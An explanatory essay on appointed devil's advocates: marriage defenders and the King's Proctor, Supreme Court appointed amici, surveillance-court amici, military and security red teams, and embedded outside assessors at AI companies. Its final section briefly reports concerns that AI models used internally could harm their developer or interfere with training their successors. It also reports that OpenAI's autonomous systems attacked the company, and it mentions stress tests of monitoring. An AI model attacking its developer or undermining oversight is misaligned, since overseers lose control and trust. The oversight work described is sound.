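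The work can also easily become routine, because a defender argues the same side in case after case, often against annulments that deserve to succeed. According to New Advent, the Church also encouraged defenders to work without pay. The rule that voided proceedings held without a defender was easy to enforce, since the file showed whether the court had summoned him, but there was no comparable way to check how hard he tried. The proceedings were valid even if he only attended and submitted a page of standard objections. *Dei Miseratione* shows that Benedict expected some defenders to be lazy, but not how many were.

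Later Church instructions forbid the defender to argue for nullity, but a defender with nothing reasonable to say for the marriage may leave the decision to the court. This spares the judges weak arguments. However, a defender who has hardly looked for arguments can do the same, and the judges may not be able to tell the difference.

The Proctor puts no burden on most honest couples and can concentrate his investigators on a few cases, but he depends on somebody noticing a problem and telling him about it. If a husband and wife kept their plan to themselves and had a genuine hotel bill to show the court, nobody might have anything to report. The 161 interventions are therefore a poor measure of how much collusion there was. They leave out the couples who escaped detection and those who never tried to collude because they feared exposure. The number of interventions can't show how large the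 second group was, but if it was large, the office did more good than its record shows.

A permanent opponent might not have stopped the 180 false petitions, because a single petition with a plausible address gives little cause for doubt. The fraud becomes obvious only when someone compares files from different courts. After the *Rapisarda* judgment, the legal publisher Family Law reported that a new centralised process was likely to include a search for addresses that had appeared in earlier divorces. Such a search would catch organisers who reuse an address, but not a couple who lie once.

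### When the law itself is in dispute

Both officials protected rules that many people thought unjust. In England, a couple who agreed to arrange a divorce could be refused one even when the marriage was plainly over, so two people who had parted on good terms could be worse off than two who hated each other. A. P. Herbert, the member of parliament who obtained the 1946 figures, had satirised this law in his novel *Holy Deadlock*. On the day he obtained them, he also asked the government to consider abolishing the provisional decree while giving the Proctor a right of appeal. English couples can now apply for a divorce jointly. An intervention in 1940 that kept two people married against both their wishes was a success by the office's standards, but its result is contrary to the aims of the present law.

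The Church still holds that a valid marriage is permanent, so for believers the defender protects something valuable. An official who always argues for the marriage can make an unjustified annulment harder to get, but he also slows justified ones. The compulsory appeal further delayed people whose marriages had never been valid. Francis wrote of Catholics whom physical or moral distance kept away from the church courts, and most of the bishops at a meeting in 2014 had asked for a simpler and more accessible process.

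## Court records: lawyers appointed to defend what no party will

In 1955 the United States Supreme Court heard a divorce case in which both spouses wanted the same result. They had lived in New York, where the law would not let them divorce, and had turned to a Virgin Islands statute that allowed people to file there after six weeks' residence. A court of appeals ruled against them, leaving nobody to defend its ruling. England had the King's Proctor for such cases, but the Supreme Court has no equivalent official, so it asked Erwin Griswold, the dean of Harvard Law School, to argue that the couple could not use the Virgin Islands courts. The justices ruled for Griswold's side, holding that the islands' legislature could make only local laws and that this one mostly affected outsiders (Morrison 2021, *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question*).

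Griswold was an appointed amicus. *Amicus curiae* is Latin for "friend of the court", and most people who file amicus briefs are volunteers with a cause to promote. An appointed amicus instead argues a position assigned by the justices, in writing and in person.

### How one side comes to be empty

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. The petitioner, who lost in a lower court, asks for a review, and the justices grant it if four of the nine agree. The respondent, who won in the lower court, normally defends that court's decision but sometimes no longer wants to.

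The respondent is often the federal government, which may have changed its position, as it did in the election-spending case. It may also think that the lower court reached the right result for the wrong reason. In *Parrish v. United States*, a case about late appeals, the government's lawyer conceded that the lower court's ruling was wrong but urged the justices not to hear the case, because the question rarely arises. Howe's *Outside attorneys appointed to argue in two cases* reports that the justices took it anyway and appointed Michael Huston to defend the ruling.

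Both parties may also want the Court to decide a case that it might not have the power to hear. In 2012, opponents of the Affordable Care Act challenged its penalty for people without health insurance. The government first argued that an older tax statute barred the lawsuit, then dropped the point. But limits on a court's power to hear a case apply even when both parties want a ruling, so the justices appointed Robert Long to argue that the statute applied. They then rejected his argument.

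In other cases the respondent is absent. For example, a man who had imported obscene films won in a trial court and did not appear when the government appealed. Morrison lists 25 appointments made for reasons other than agreement between the parties, such as an absent respondent or an inadequate brief. Only two came after 1990, around when large law firms began looking for unrepresented clients so that their lawyers could argue at the Court.

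If the government admits that the lower court made a mistake, the justices could reverse the ruling without hearing argument. Morrison argues against this because a later administration may change its mind again, the lower-court judges may have been right, and Congress may have meant the law to be harsher than the government now wants. William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, complained in 1981 that the Court routinely threw out judgments the government had questioned "without any independent examination of the merits". In *Pepper v. United States*, a sentencing case, the Justice Department asked the Court to send the case back to the lower court. The Court instead appointed a lawyer to defend the lower court's decision, as Frost notes in *Academic round-up*.

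### What the order asks for

The order is usually a single sentence that names the lawyer and the position. Most orders ask for an argument "in support of the judgment below", which leaves the lawyer free to find better reasons than the lower court gave. Other orders are narrower. On 6 May 2026, in *Beaird v. United States*, the Court invited Anthony Dick, a Washington lawyer, to argue that a 1993 precedent "still correctly states the rule" on one question of sentencing law.

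The precedent at issue, *Stinson v. United States*, requires judges to follow the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines unless it breaks the law or plainly misreads the guideline it explains. A court had given Kendrick Beaird a longer sentencing range because his handgun had what the commentary counts as a large magazine. He argued the commentary read the guideline too broadly. Wise (2026), in *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference*, reports that the Justice Department agreed with him that *Stinson* was out of date, but still thought the commission that writes the guidelines was best placed to settle disputes about them.

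The wording mattered because, if the order had asked Dick to support the judgment, he could have argued that Beaird's sentence was correct under any rule and left *Stinson* without a defender. The justices instead gave him a proposition to defend, so that someone would contest the point on which the parties agreed. They heard the case in October. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a commentary from an advocacy site, took the questioning as a sign that the conservative justices would accept some deference to the commission. That could mean a win for Dick or for the government's middle position.

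### The constitutional objection

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". Judges have long read this to mean real disputes between opponents with something at stake. A court that answers questions nobody disputes starts to resemble a legislature. An appointed amicus gives the judges a second argument but has no stake in the outcome, so it isn't obvious that appointing one creates a real dispute when the parties agree.

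The Court gave its fullest answer in *United States v. Windsor*, decided on 26 June 2013. Edith Windsor had paid more than $360,000 in estate tax because the Defense of Marriage Act did not recognise her marriage to a woman. The Obama administration agreed with her that the Act was unconstitutional, but refused to refund the money until the Supreme Court ruled that it was. The House of Representatives joined the case and hired lawyers to defend the Act, so the justices did not need to appoint anyone to do that. They did appoint the law professor Vicki Jackson as an amicus to argue that they had no power to decide the case.

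Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, rejected her argument by separating two requirements. The Constitution requires a real stake, and the government had one because a ruling for Windsor would cost the Treasury the unpaid refund. Courts require vigorous argument on both sides as a matter of prudence, and the House had provided it. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the Court could rule, but only because the House had joined. Three dissenters thought the agreement between Windsor and the government ended the dispute.

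Under Kennedy's reasoning, an appointed amicus can help meet the second requirement, but the parties must still meet the first by having a stake in the case. Morrison finds the basis of the ruling "less than clear" and thinks it rested mostly on practical considerations. One was that Windsor would otherwise have been worse off for persuading the government than if the government had opposed her.

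A court can also misuse the power to appoint. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), appeal judges invited outside groups to argue a constitutional theory that neither side had raised, then decided the case on it. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the decision because judges are supposed to rule on the dispute the parties bring. A judge who picks both the question and the person to argue it has taken over much of the advocate's work.

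Two studies examine which cases the justices should have declined. In *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae* (2011), Goldman counted 43 cases since 1954 in which no party argued one side, or about two every three years. He approved of appointments on questions that concern the courts themselves, such as whether they have power over a case. He objected where the parties were entitled to give up an argument and had chosen to, because the Court then seems to be seeking out questions it wants to answer. Using three criteria of his own, he judged 15 of the 43 appointments (35%) probably ill-advised. He was criticising the Court's decision to take up those questions, not how well the appointed lawyers argued.

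Morrison is more forgiving. He sorts the cases by the question on which the parties agreed:

- whether a court had jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to hear the case
- what a statute meant
- a constitutional question that did not involve a statute
- whether a statute was constitutional

He thinks the Court had to answer the first kind of question and was usually right to answer the next two, because other people needed to know the rule. He wants more restraint when nobody with a stake defends a law that Congress passed.

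Morrison's main example is *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). A law firm under investigation argued that Congress had wrongly limited the president's power to dismiss the head of a consumer agency, and the government agreed. Morrison thinks the Court should have waited. Any president who wanted to test the limit could dismiss the director, who could then sue, giving the Court two real opponents. The question in *Windsor* might never have come back that way. Morrison had filed a brief in *Seila Law* urging the justices not to decide, so he was defending his own earlier position. His argument is still a good one, because waiting would have done little harm and produced a better contest. It is weaker when the government now thinks a prisoner's sentence is unlawful, because the prisoner would have to wait in prison.

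### Who gets the invitation

The justices follow no published procedure in choosing a lawyer. *When Appointing Friends of the Court, Justices Are Friendliest Toward White Men* (Liptak, 2016) describes a 2016 study of their choices by Katherine Shaw, a law professor. She identified 59 appointed lawyers. Of the most recent 26, 25 had clerked for Supreme Court justices, and the other had clerked for Justice Alito when he was an appeals judge. Women received about 10% of the appointments but presented 23% of all arguments in the term ending that year. Most appointees were arguing at the Court for the first time.

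Each justice is responsible for one or more regions of the country, and Howe also writes that the Court often picks a former clerk of the justice whose region the case comes from. Huston had clerked for Chief Justice John Roberts, who covers the region *Parrish* came from. Dick had clerked for Alito, who covers Texas, where Beaird's case began.

Shaw compared the system to patronage and suggested open applications. Appointing people the justices know could make the opposition better or worse. A justice who has worked with someone for a year knows whether that person is careful and able, and a former clerk knows what the justices find persuasive. But people who share a judge's training may overlook the same arguments as the judge. Shaw's counts show who was invited, but testing either effect would require comparing the briefs of insiders and outsiders.

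The published totals differ because the researchers counted different things. Empirical SCOTUS's *The Invitation List* (2018) searched the Court's orders for one phrase and found 51 invitations since 1966. Bloomberg BNA's *A Supreme Court First* (2017) reported a total of 61 lawyers. Goldman left out cases in which someone argued each side. The researchers agree that the practice has become more common, and Shaw counted 19 appointments in the decade before her study.

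### Cases won and lost

*Bob Jones University v. United States* is the best-known case in which an appointed lawyer won. The tax authorities had denied the university an exemption because of its racial policies, which included a ban on interracial dating, and a court of appeals had upheld the denial. The Reagan administration then decided that the law did not allow this, so the Supreme Court appointed William Coleman to defend the appeals court's ruling. He won by eight votes to one on 24 May 1983. Coleman had helped to write the winning argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in schools, so he presumably already believed in the side he was appointed to defend.

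Paul Cassell believed in his side too. In 1968 Congress passed a law to get around *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Governments of both parties mostly ignored the law. Cassell, a law professor and persistent critic of *Miranda*, persuaded an appeals court to apply it even though the prosecutors would not rely on it. The Supreme Court appointed him to defend that decision in *Dickerson v. United States* and ruled against him by seven votes to two on 26 June 2000. Coleman and Cassell were sincere dissenters as well as appointed contrarians, so their cases don't show how hard a lawyer works for an assigned side he doubts.

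In *Seila Law*, the Court appointed Paul Clement, who had been solicitor general, the government's chief lawyer at the Supreme Court. He argued that the limits on dismissing the agency's director were lawful, and also that the justices should not decide the question in this case. He lost by five votes to four on 29 June 2020.

*Terry v. United States* is the best evidence that an abandoned argument can be strong. Tarahrick Terry was serving a long sentence for possessing less than four grams of crack cocaine, and asked for a shorter one under a 2018 law. The government had opposed him in the lower courts. In March 2021, under a new president and on the day its brief was due, it told the justices that he was right. They appointed Adam Mortara, a Chicago lawyer, to defend the ruling against Terry. On 14 June 2021, all nine justices agreed that the 2018 law did not cover him. If the Court had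 accepted the government's new view without argument, it would have adopted a reading of the law that every justice rejected after hearing both sides.

Howe lists four appointees in the term that ended in mid-2025, and all four lost. One of them, Christopher Michel, had to defend Richard Glossip's death sentence, which the victim's family supported but Oklahoma no longer wanted. The state's attorney general had agreed that Glossip's murder conviction should not stand, because prosecutors had let their main witness give false testimony, but a state court refused to set it aside. On 25 February 2025, five of the eight justices taking part ordered a new trial.

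The appointed lawyers lost the other three cases, one of them narrowly. Michael McGinley lost *Hewitt v. United States*, a sentencing case, by five votes to four. In *Parrish*, eight justices ruled against Huston's side, and the ninth wanted to dismiss the case without deciding it. Christopher Mills lost unanimously in *Martin v. United States*, in which a family sued over an FBI raid on the wrong house.

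Several more appointees lost in 2026. Howe's *Justices appoint lawyer to argue restitution case in the fall* describes how the justices appointed John Bash to defend a ruling against Holsey Ellingburg, who was challenging federal efforts to collect restitution from him. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court held that restitution under the federal statute is a criminal punishment, so the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment applies to it.

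The election-spending case, another of the 2026 losses, shows why the task can be hard. The court of appeals had upheld the spending caps because it had to follow a 2001 Supreme Court precedent, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains in a note on the decision. The Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, and the FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026) confirms that it overruled this one on 30 June. Roman Martinez was therefore defending judges who had correctly followed a precedent that the justices were free to overrule.

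### How often appointees win

Morrison's list covers cases from 1955 to 2020 in which the parties agreed. In 39 of them, the Court decided the question it had given to an amicus, and the amicus's position won in six (15%).

| Question on which the parties agreed | Decided | Appointee's position won |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a court had jurisdiction | 9 | 1 |
| What a statute meant | 20 | 4 |
| Constitutional question not about a statute | 4 | 1 |
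| Whether a statute was constitutional | 6 | 0 |
| All | 39 | 6 |

The six are the Virgin Islands divorce case, *Bob Jones*, an immigration case from 1968 (*Cheng Fan Kwok*) and three sentencing cases (*Irizarry* in 2008, *Setser* in 2012 and *Beckles* in 2017). The count omits one case that the Court dismissed and one question that the Court did not decide. *Windsor* counts as a loss for Jackson on jurisdiction. The list predates *Terry*.

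Most appointees defend the ruling under review, so the natural comparison is with how often the Court upholds such rulings. SCOTUSblog's *Circuit Scorecard* (2021) shows that the Court affirmed in 14 of 69 cases in the 2020–21 term, or 20%. Two of the 14 started in the Supreme Court, so they had no lower-court ruling to uphold. Without them, the Court affirmed in 12 of 67, or 18%, which is close to the appointees' 15%.

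One term is a small sample, though, and the Court reversed lower courts unusually often in 2020–21. Bloomberg Law's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* reports that petitioners win 61.2% of the time over the long run, so the side defending the ruling wins about 39%. At that rate, 39 ordinary respondents would win about fifteen cases. The appointees won six, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

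Inexperience accounts for little of it. The same article reports that lawyers new to the Court won 55.1% of the time when they argued for the petitioner, only about six points below the average. The cases are a better explanation. The government usually wants to keep its victories and employs some of the best lawyers in the field, so its decision to give one up suggests the position is weak. Empirical SCOTUS likewise concludes that the justices probably know early that many of these positions are unlikely to succeed. It found an average majority of seven votes across the cases with invited amici.

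Good advocates can therefore have a low win rate. At least six of the 33 losses, including *Seila Law*, came by a single vote. Winning doesn't prove that an argument was sound, either. In 1989 the justices asked John Roberts, then a young lawyer, to defend a man facing a civil penalty about 220 times the government's loss. Roberts won unanimously, but the Court disavowed the decision less than ten years later.

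A better measure would be how much appointees change what the Court writes, including when they lose. An amicus might persuade the justices to rule more narrowly or to address a difficulty both parties skipped. A researcher could check this by comparing each appointee's brief with the opinion and the other briefs in the case. None of the three studies attempted this.

### An adviser without a side

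In February 2025, the Justice Department and the defendant in *United States v. Adams* both wanted the case dropped. A grand jury had charged Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and taking illegal foreign campaign contributions. The department ordered its prosecutors to drop the charges. It said that the case was interfering with his re-election campaign and his ability to help enforce immigration law, and that it had not assessed the evidence. It wanted to drop the charges "without prejudice", which would let it bring them again later. Adams consented in writing.

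Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, resigned rather than carry out the order. In a letter that soon became public, she wrote that the mayor's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in exchange for ending the case. The lawyers denied it. Several other prosecutors also resigned.

Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop charges after an indictment, but judges have very little power to refuse, since they cannot prosecute anyone themselves. Both parties before Judge Dale Ho wanted the charges dropped, so nobody was testing their reasons. On 21 February he appointed Paul Clement, the lawyer who had lost *Seila Law*. Ho asked him to address a set of questions without telling him which answers to defend. They included what standard a judge should apply, whether the judge could look beyond the parties' papers, and when a dismissal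 should be permanent.

On 7 March, Clement advised Ho to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which would bar prosecutors from bringing them again. He reasoned that if prosecutors could revive the charges, Mayor Adams would be under threat while making decisions that the federal government cared about. By then Adams's own lawyers had also asked for a dismissal with prejudice, but the government still wanted to be able to revive the case. Ho dismissed it with prejudice on 2 April. He wrote that he could not force the government to prosecute, that its stated reasons for dropping the case lacked support, and that the arrangement looked like a bargain.

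Clement had no assigned side in this case, so he was closer to a neutral expert than an appointed contrarian. That left him free to suggest a practical solution that an advocate for continuing the prosecution might never have proposed. The drawback was that nobody had a duty to make the strongest case for refusing permission altogether. Outside groups asked Ho to refuse, but he did not have to hear from them.

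Five years earlier, Judge Emmet Sullivan in Washington had taken the other approach. In May 2020 the Justice Department moved to drop its case against Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser to President Trump who had pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI. Sullivan appointed John Gleeson, a retired judge who had just co-written a newspaper article criticising the request, to oppose it. In his brief, Gleeson accused the department of a gross abuse of power. Flynn's lawyers asked a higher court to end the case at once, and the dispute over Sullivan's authority lasted for months. Trump pardoned Flynn that November, before Sullivan had ruled.

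Sullivan received a sharper attack on the government's reasons, and Ho received usable advice within two weeks. Two cases with such different facts are too few to show that either approach is generally better. But an appointed adviser may settle on a sensible compromise before anyone has made the best argument against it.

The most damaging information in the Adams case came from prosecutors who had seen the events and resigned over them, not from the parties' motion or the appointed lawyer. Clement could analyse their letters once they were public. But if Sassoon had signed the motion and kept quiet, Clement would have had much less to analyse, and no power of his own to question witnesses about what the two sides had discussed.

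### Amici in the surveillance court

Access to information matters even more in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government applications for secret surveillance in national security cases. The target cannot respond to an application because they must not know about it. For decades the judges usually heard only the government's lawyers.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the court had approved the bulk collection of telephone records. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to keep a panel of at least five outside experts, eligible for security clearances, to serve as amici. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds in writing that an appointment would be inappropriate. The experts may argue for privacy and civil liberties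 or explain technology. They see the application and any other material the judge considers relevant.

Appointing amici can work well when the problem appears in documents they can read. In 2018 the court reviewed the FBI's rules for searching a database of intercepted communications. Its amici could read the government's own reports of improper searches, some covering tens of thousands of people. They argued that the rules were inadequate, partly because the FBI did not keep a separate record of its searches for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed with them on important points. The government appealed and lost in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

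The same arrangement offers little protection against omissions. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Some of the missing facts would have weakened the case against Page. The court had appointed no amicus for those applications. An amicus who saw only the applications might have questioned their reasoning, but could not have known what the FBI had left in its files. The inspector general found the problems because he could read those files and interview the agents.

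In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give the amici a larger role and more access, but the bill containing the change never became law. The case for access is strong because the government decides what goes into the application and can gain from what it leaves out. The government objects that wider access exposes sources and slows urgent requests. Random checks of the underlying files after approval would avoid the delay and still give agents a reason to write complete applications.

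### What stands in for a client

An ordinary lawyer has a client who knows the facts, can correct mistakes and will suffer if the case goes badly. An appointed amicus usually has no such client. The amicus also did not choose the witnesses or documents, and cannot appeal.

These gaps do less harm in the Supreme Court than they would in a trial, because the justices mostly decide questions of law on a record that the lower courts already fixed. In *Bob Jones* and *Terry*, the government had defended the position until late in the case, so the appointee could build on the work of a committed opponent. Other people with a stake often help too. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court appointed a lawyer to argue that judges inside a federal agency did not count as "officers", and associations of such judges filed briefs on the same side. An amicus who joins a dispute in which the parties cooperated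 from the start has no earlier opponent's work to build on.

Having no client also gives the amicus some freedom. Nobody can settle the case without the amicus's knowledge or order the amicus to drop an awkward point. Clement in *Seila Law* and Martinez in the election case both told the justices that perhaps they should not be deciding the case at all, an argument that a client eager for a ruling might have forbidden.

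The work is unpaid, and Liptak notes that it can take months. The reward is mostly reputation, because arguing at the Supreme Court helps a career and the nine justices and much of the profession judge the performance. This reward does not depend on winning. Bloomberg BNA reports that the Court gave Mortara a second case in February 2017, before it had decided his first, *Beckles*. He was the first lawyer to be invited twice. Mortara thought the Court might have chosen him because he had already argued the second case in the lower court, also by appointment. The Court's public thanks are less informative about performance, because the chief justice customarily tells appointees that they have "ably discharged" their responsibility.

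Separating the reward from the result helps here, since a lawyer whose pay depended on winning would have good reason to decline such unpromising cases. But it also carries a risk, because an appointee who hopes to impress the justices may soften an argument that would annoy them or drop one they would find eccentric. Lawyers have a professional duty not to hold back in this way, though experiments would have to test whether duty alone produces full effort.

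Publicity offers some protection when an appointed lawyer leaves out the best argument. Supreme Court briefs are public, so a specialist can point out the omission, and an outside group can make the argument in its own brief. In the surveillance court, most of what an amicus writes stays secret, so usually only the judge and the government's lawyers can notice that an argument is missing, and the government's lawyers have no reason to mention it.

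## Case reports: red teams and embedded assessors

An appointed lawyer works from documents that others have assembled. A red team can sometimes do better, because it can attack what it is criticising and report what happened. The name comes from Cold War military games in which the red side played the Soviet Union, and organisations now use it for quite different jobs.

Some red teams argue against a judgment, such as an intelligence estimate that a neighbour will not attack. Others play the enemy in an exercise, so that commanders can practise against someone who is trying to beat them. Still others test a working defence by attacking it, for example by trying to carry a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint.

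Only an attack on a defence gives a clear pass or fail. An argument against an estimate may take decades to check, and the result of an exercise depends partly on rules that the host writes. Even with attacks, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because it proves that the defence has a gap, whereas a tester who gets caught may simply have chosen a weak attack.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

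In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not start a war it expected to lose, and had explained away the preparations along the border. After an official inquiry by the Agranat Commission, military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's Aramaic name, Ipcha Mistabra, means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

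Fifty years later, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, was deterred from attacking, but the unit's head disagreed. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article relaying a Channel 12 television report, describes two papers he wrote on 21 and 26 September 2023. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He repeated the argument at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on 27 September, ten days before Hamas attacked on 7 October.

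The officer wrote that both papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, but that doesn't show that they read them. At least one senior official, the head of military intelligence, apparently heard the argument in person ten days before the attack. But the account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, when anyone in Israeli intelligence had reason to show that they had seen the attack coming. As reported, the warning gave no date, place or method, so an official who accepted it might have prepared for rocket fire rather than a mass ground invasion.

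Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit no longer mattered by October 2023. The Cipher Brief describes a team of a handful of people. A small unit can still be right, but the army had given senior officers little reason to treat its papers as important.

One correct warning doesn't show how good the unit was. A unit that must argue against every assessment will sometimes be right by chance, and a commander who has read many false alarms may reasonably discount the next one. Counting the unit's earlier right and wrong warnings would help show whether its readers were careless.

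Senior officers also dismissed people who had no duty to disagree. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a signals intelligence sergeant's email warning just before the attack that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Lawfare, another junior officer sent her superiors three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians. Experiments can test whether groups discount a critic because disagreeing is the critic's job, but in this case sincere dissenters with direct evidence fared no better than appointed ones.

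### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union. Members of a presidential advisory board asked for a rival assessment, and in 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Government analysts, known as Team A, prepared the usual estimate while three panels of outsiders, known as Team B, studied the same secret material. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, caused most of the controversy.

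The panel's members were sincere dissenters, so they were unlikely to hold back. The organisers had chosen people known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did, as the panel acknowledged in its report. The panel argued forcefully that CIA analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

The panel's forecasts turned out badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested this might mean the Soviet navy had already deployed one in secret. Someone who reasons like this can never find evidence against a threat, because they treat a failed search as a sign of concealment.

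Team A was wrong in the same direction as Team B. A CIA review in 1989 found that official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, at least, Team B pushed the official view further from the truth. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet aims, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

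The Senate intelligence committee reviewed the 1976 exercise in 1978 and criticised the narrow range of opinion on the panel, but not the idea of competing analysis. A second panel that thought the CIA was overstating the threat would have been useful. Whoever appoints a contrarian has to decide which side lacks an advocate, and the people pressing for the exercise had already decided that the CIA was too relaxed about the threat.

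### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game in the summer of 2002 that combined computer simulation with live exercises and involved some 13,500 people. The blue side, representing American forces, tested new ideas about fast warfare based on superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf.

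Van Riper sent messages by motorcycle instead of by radio, which blue expected to intercept. When the blue fleet approached, he attacked first, with a large volley of missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the game. They then told Van Riper to switch on air-defence radars so that blue could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft carrying blue troops. He gave up command of the red side after learning that the controllers were overruling his orders. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, later conceded in its report that it had restricted the red side until the ending was effectively scripted.

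Restarting the game was reasonable, because thousands of soldiers had a fixed schedule of live drills and would have learned very little from an exercise that ended within days. But once the organisers had ruled out red's best moves, a blue victory could no longer show that the new ideas worked. Anyone who saw only the final result could not have known this. The public learned of the restrictions because Van Riper complained and the press obtained his account.

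### The airport tests

In June 2015 ABC News reported that covert testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who searched him missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training.

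If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, bad luck can't explain the 96% failure rate, because the true rate was probably between 88% and 98%. The figure is weaker evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, because the department kept the full report secret and outsiders can't tell how the testers chose their methods or how difficult those methods were.

The testers had an advantage over the Israeli officer and Van Riper, because they didn't have to persuade anyone that their argument was good or that the umpires had been fair. Officials acted within days, but in 2017 ABC News reported that screeners had failed a later round of tests about 80% of the time. The two rounds may have differed in difficulty, but a rate that high suggests the main weaknesses remained.

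### How the critic fails

The Israeli papers show how an organisation can hear a critic and carry on as before. No one who received the papers had to answer them, whereas the advocate for a proposed saint had to reply to the promoter of the faith in writing. In Millennium Challenge, the critic had the officers' full attention, but the command whose ideas he was testing also controlled the rules.

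Capture by the host is harder to document because a captured critic avoids writing anything embarrassing, so there is usually no scandal to investigate. The Israeli unit depended on military intelligence for its staff and rank. That could have made it timid, but its chief still dissented in 2023, which shows that a host can weaken a critic without capturing him.

The opposite danger is that a red team exaggerates. A permanent red team may need to keep finding problems to justify its budget. Team B had no permanent budget to protect, but its members probably overstated the threat because they believed in it. Choosing committed outsiders makes capture less likely, but it can bring in people who treat every gap in the evidence as a sign of danger.

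All four cases are well known because something went dramatically wrong, so they can't show how often red teams fail in each of these ways.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw an AI model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because developers use new models internally long before release, and during that time a model could do harm inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the company.

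In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These assessors are mostly neutral investigators, since they are free to conclude that the company is right. Some of their work is also red teaming, in that they attack a defence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its models and has a preliminary agreement to do so again.

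In both cases the company chose its own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) names METR as the embedded team and lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Signal and Syntax notes that since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a board of trustees, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer.

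OpenAI announced its arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). It also vets individual staff, at least at Transluce, for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but a government appoints those examiners and the bank can't dismiss them. The Supreme Court comparison fails for a similar reason, since the judges choose the lawyer.

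The terms for three of the teams show how much control the companies keep:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records; approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
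| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

The details about METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. OpenAI can ask its assessors to make redactions and to delay publication.

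Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. If Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise, the public will miss some of the most important findings. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not settled. How much this protects the public depends on whether the committee acts on the findings.

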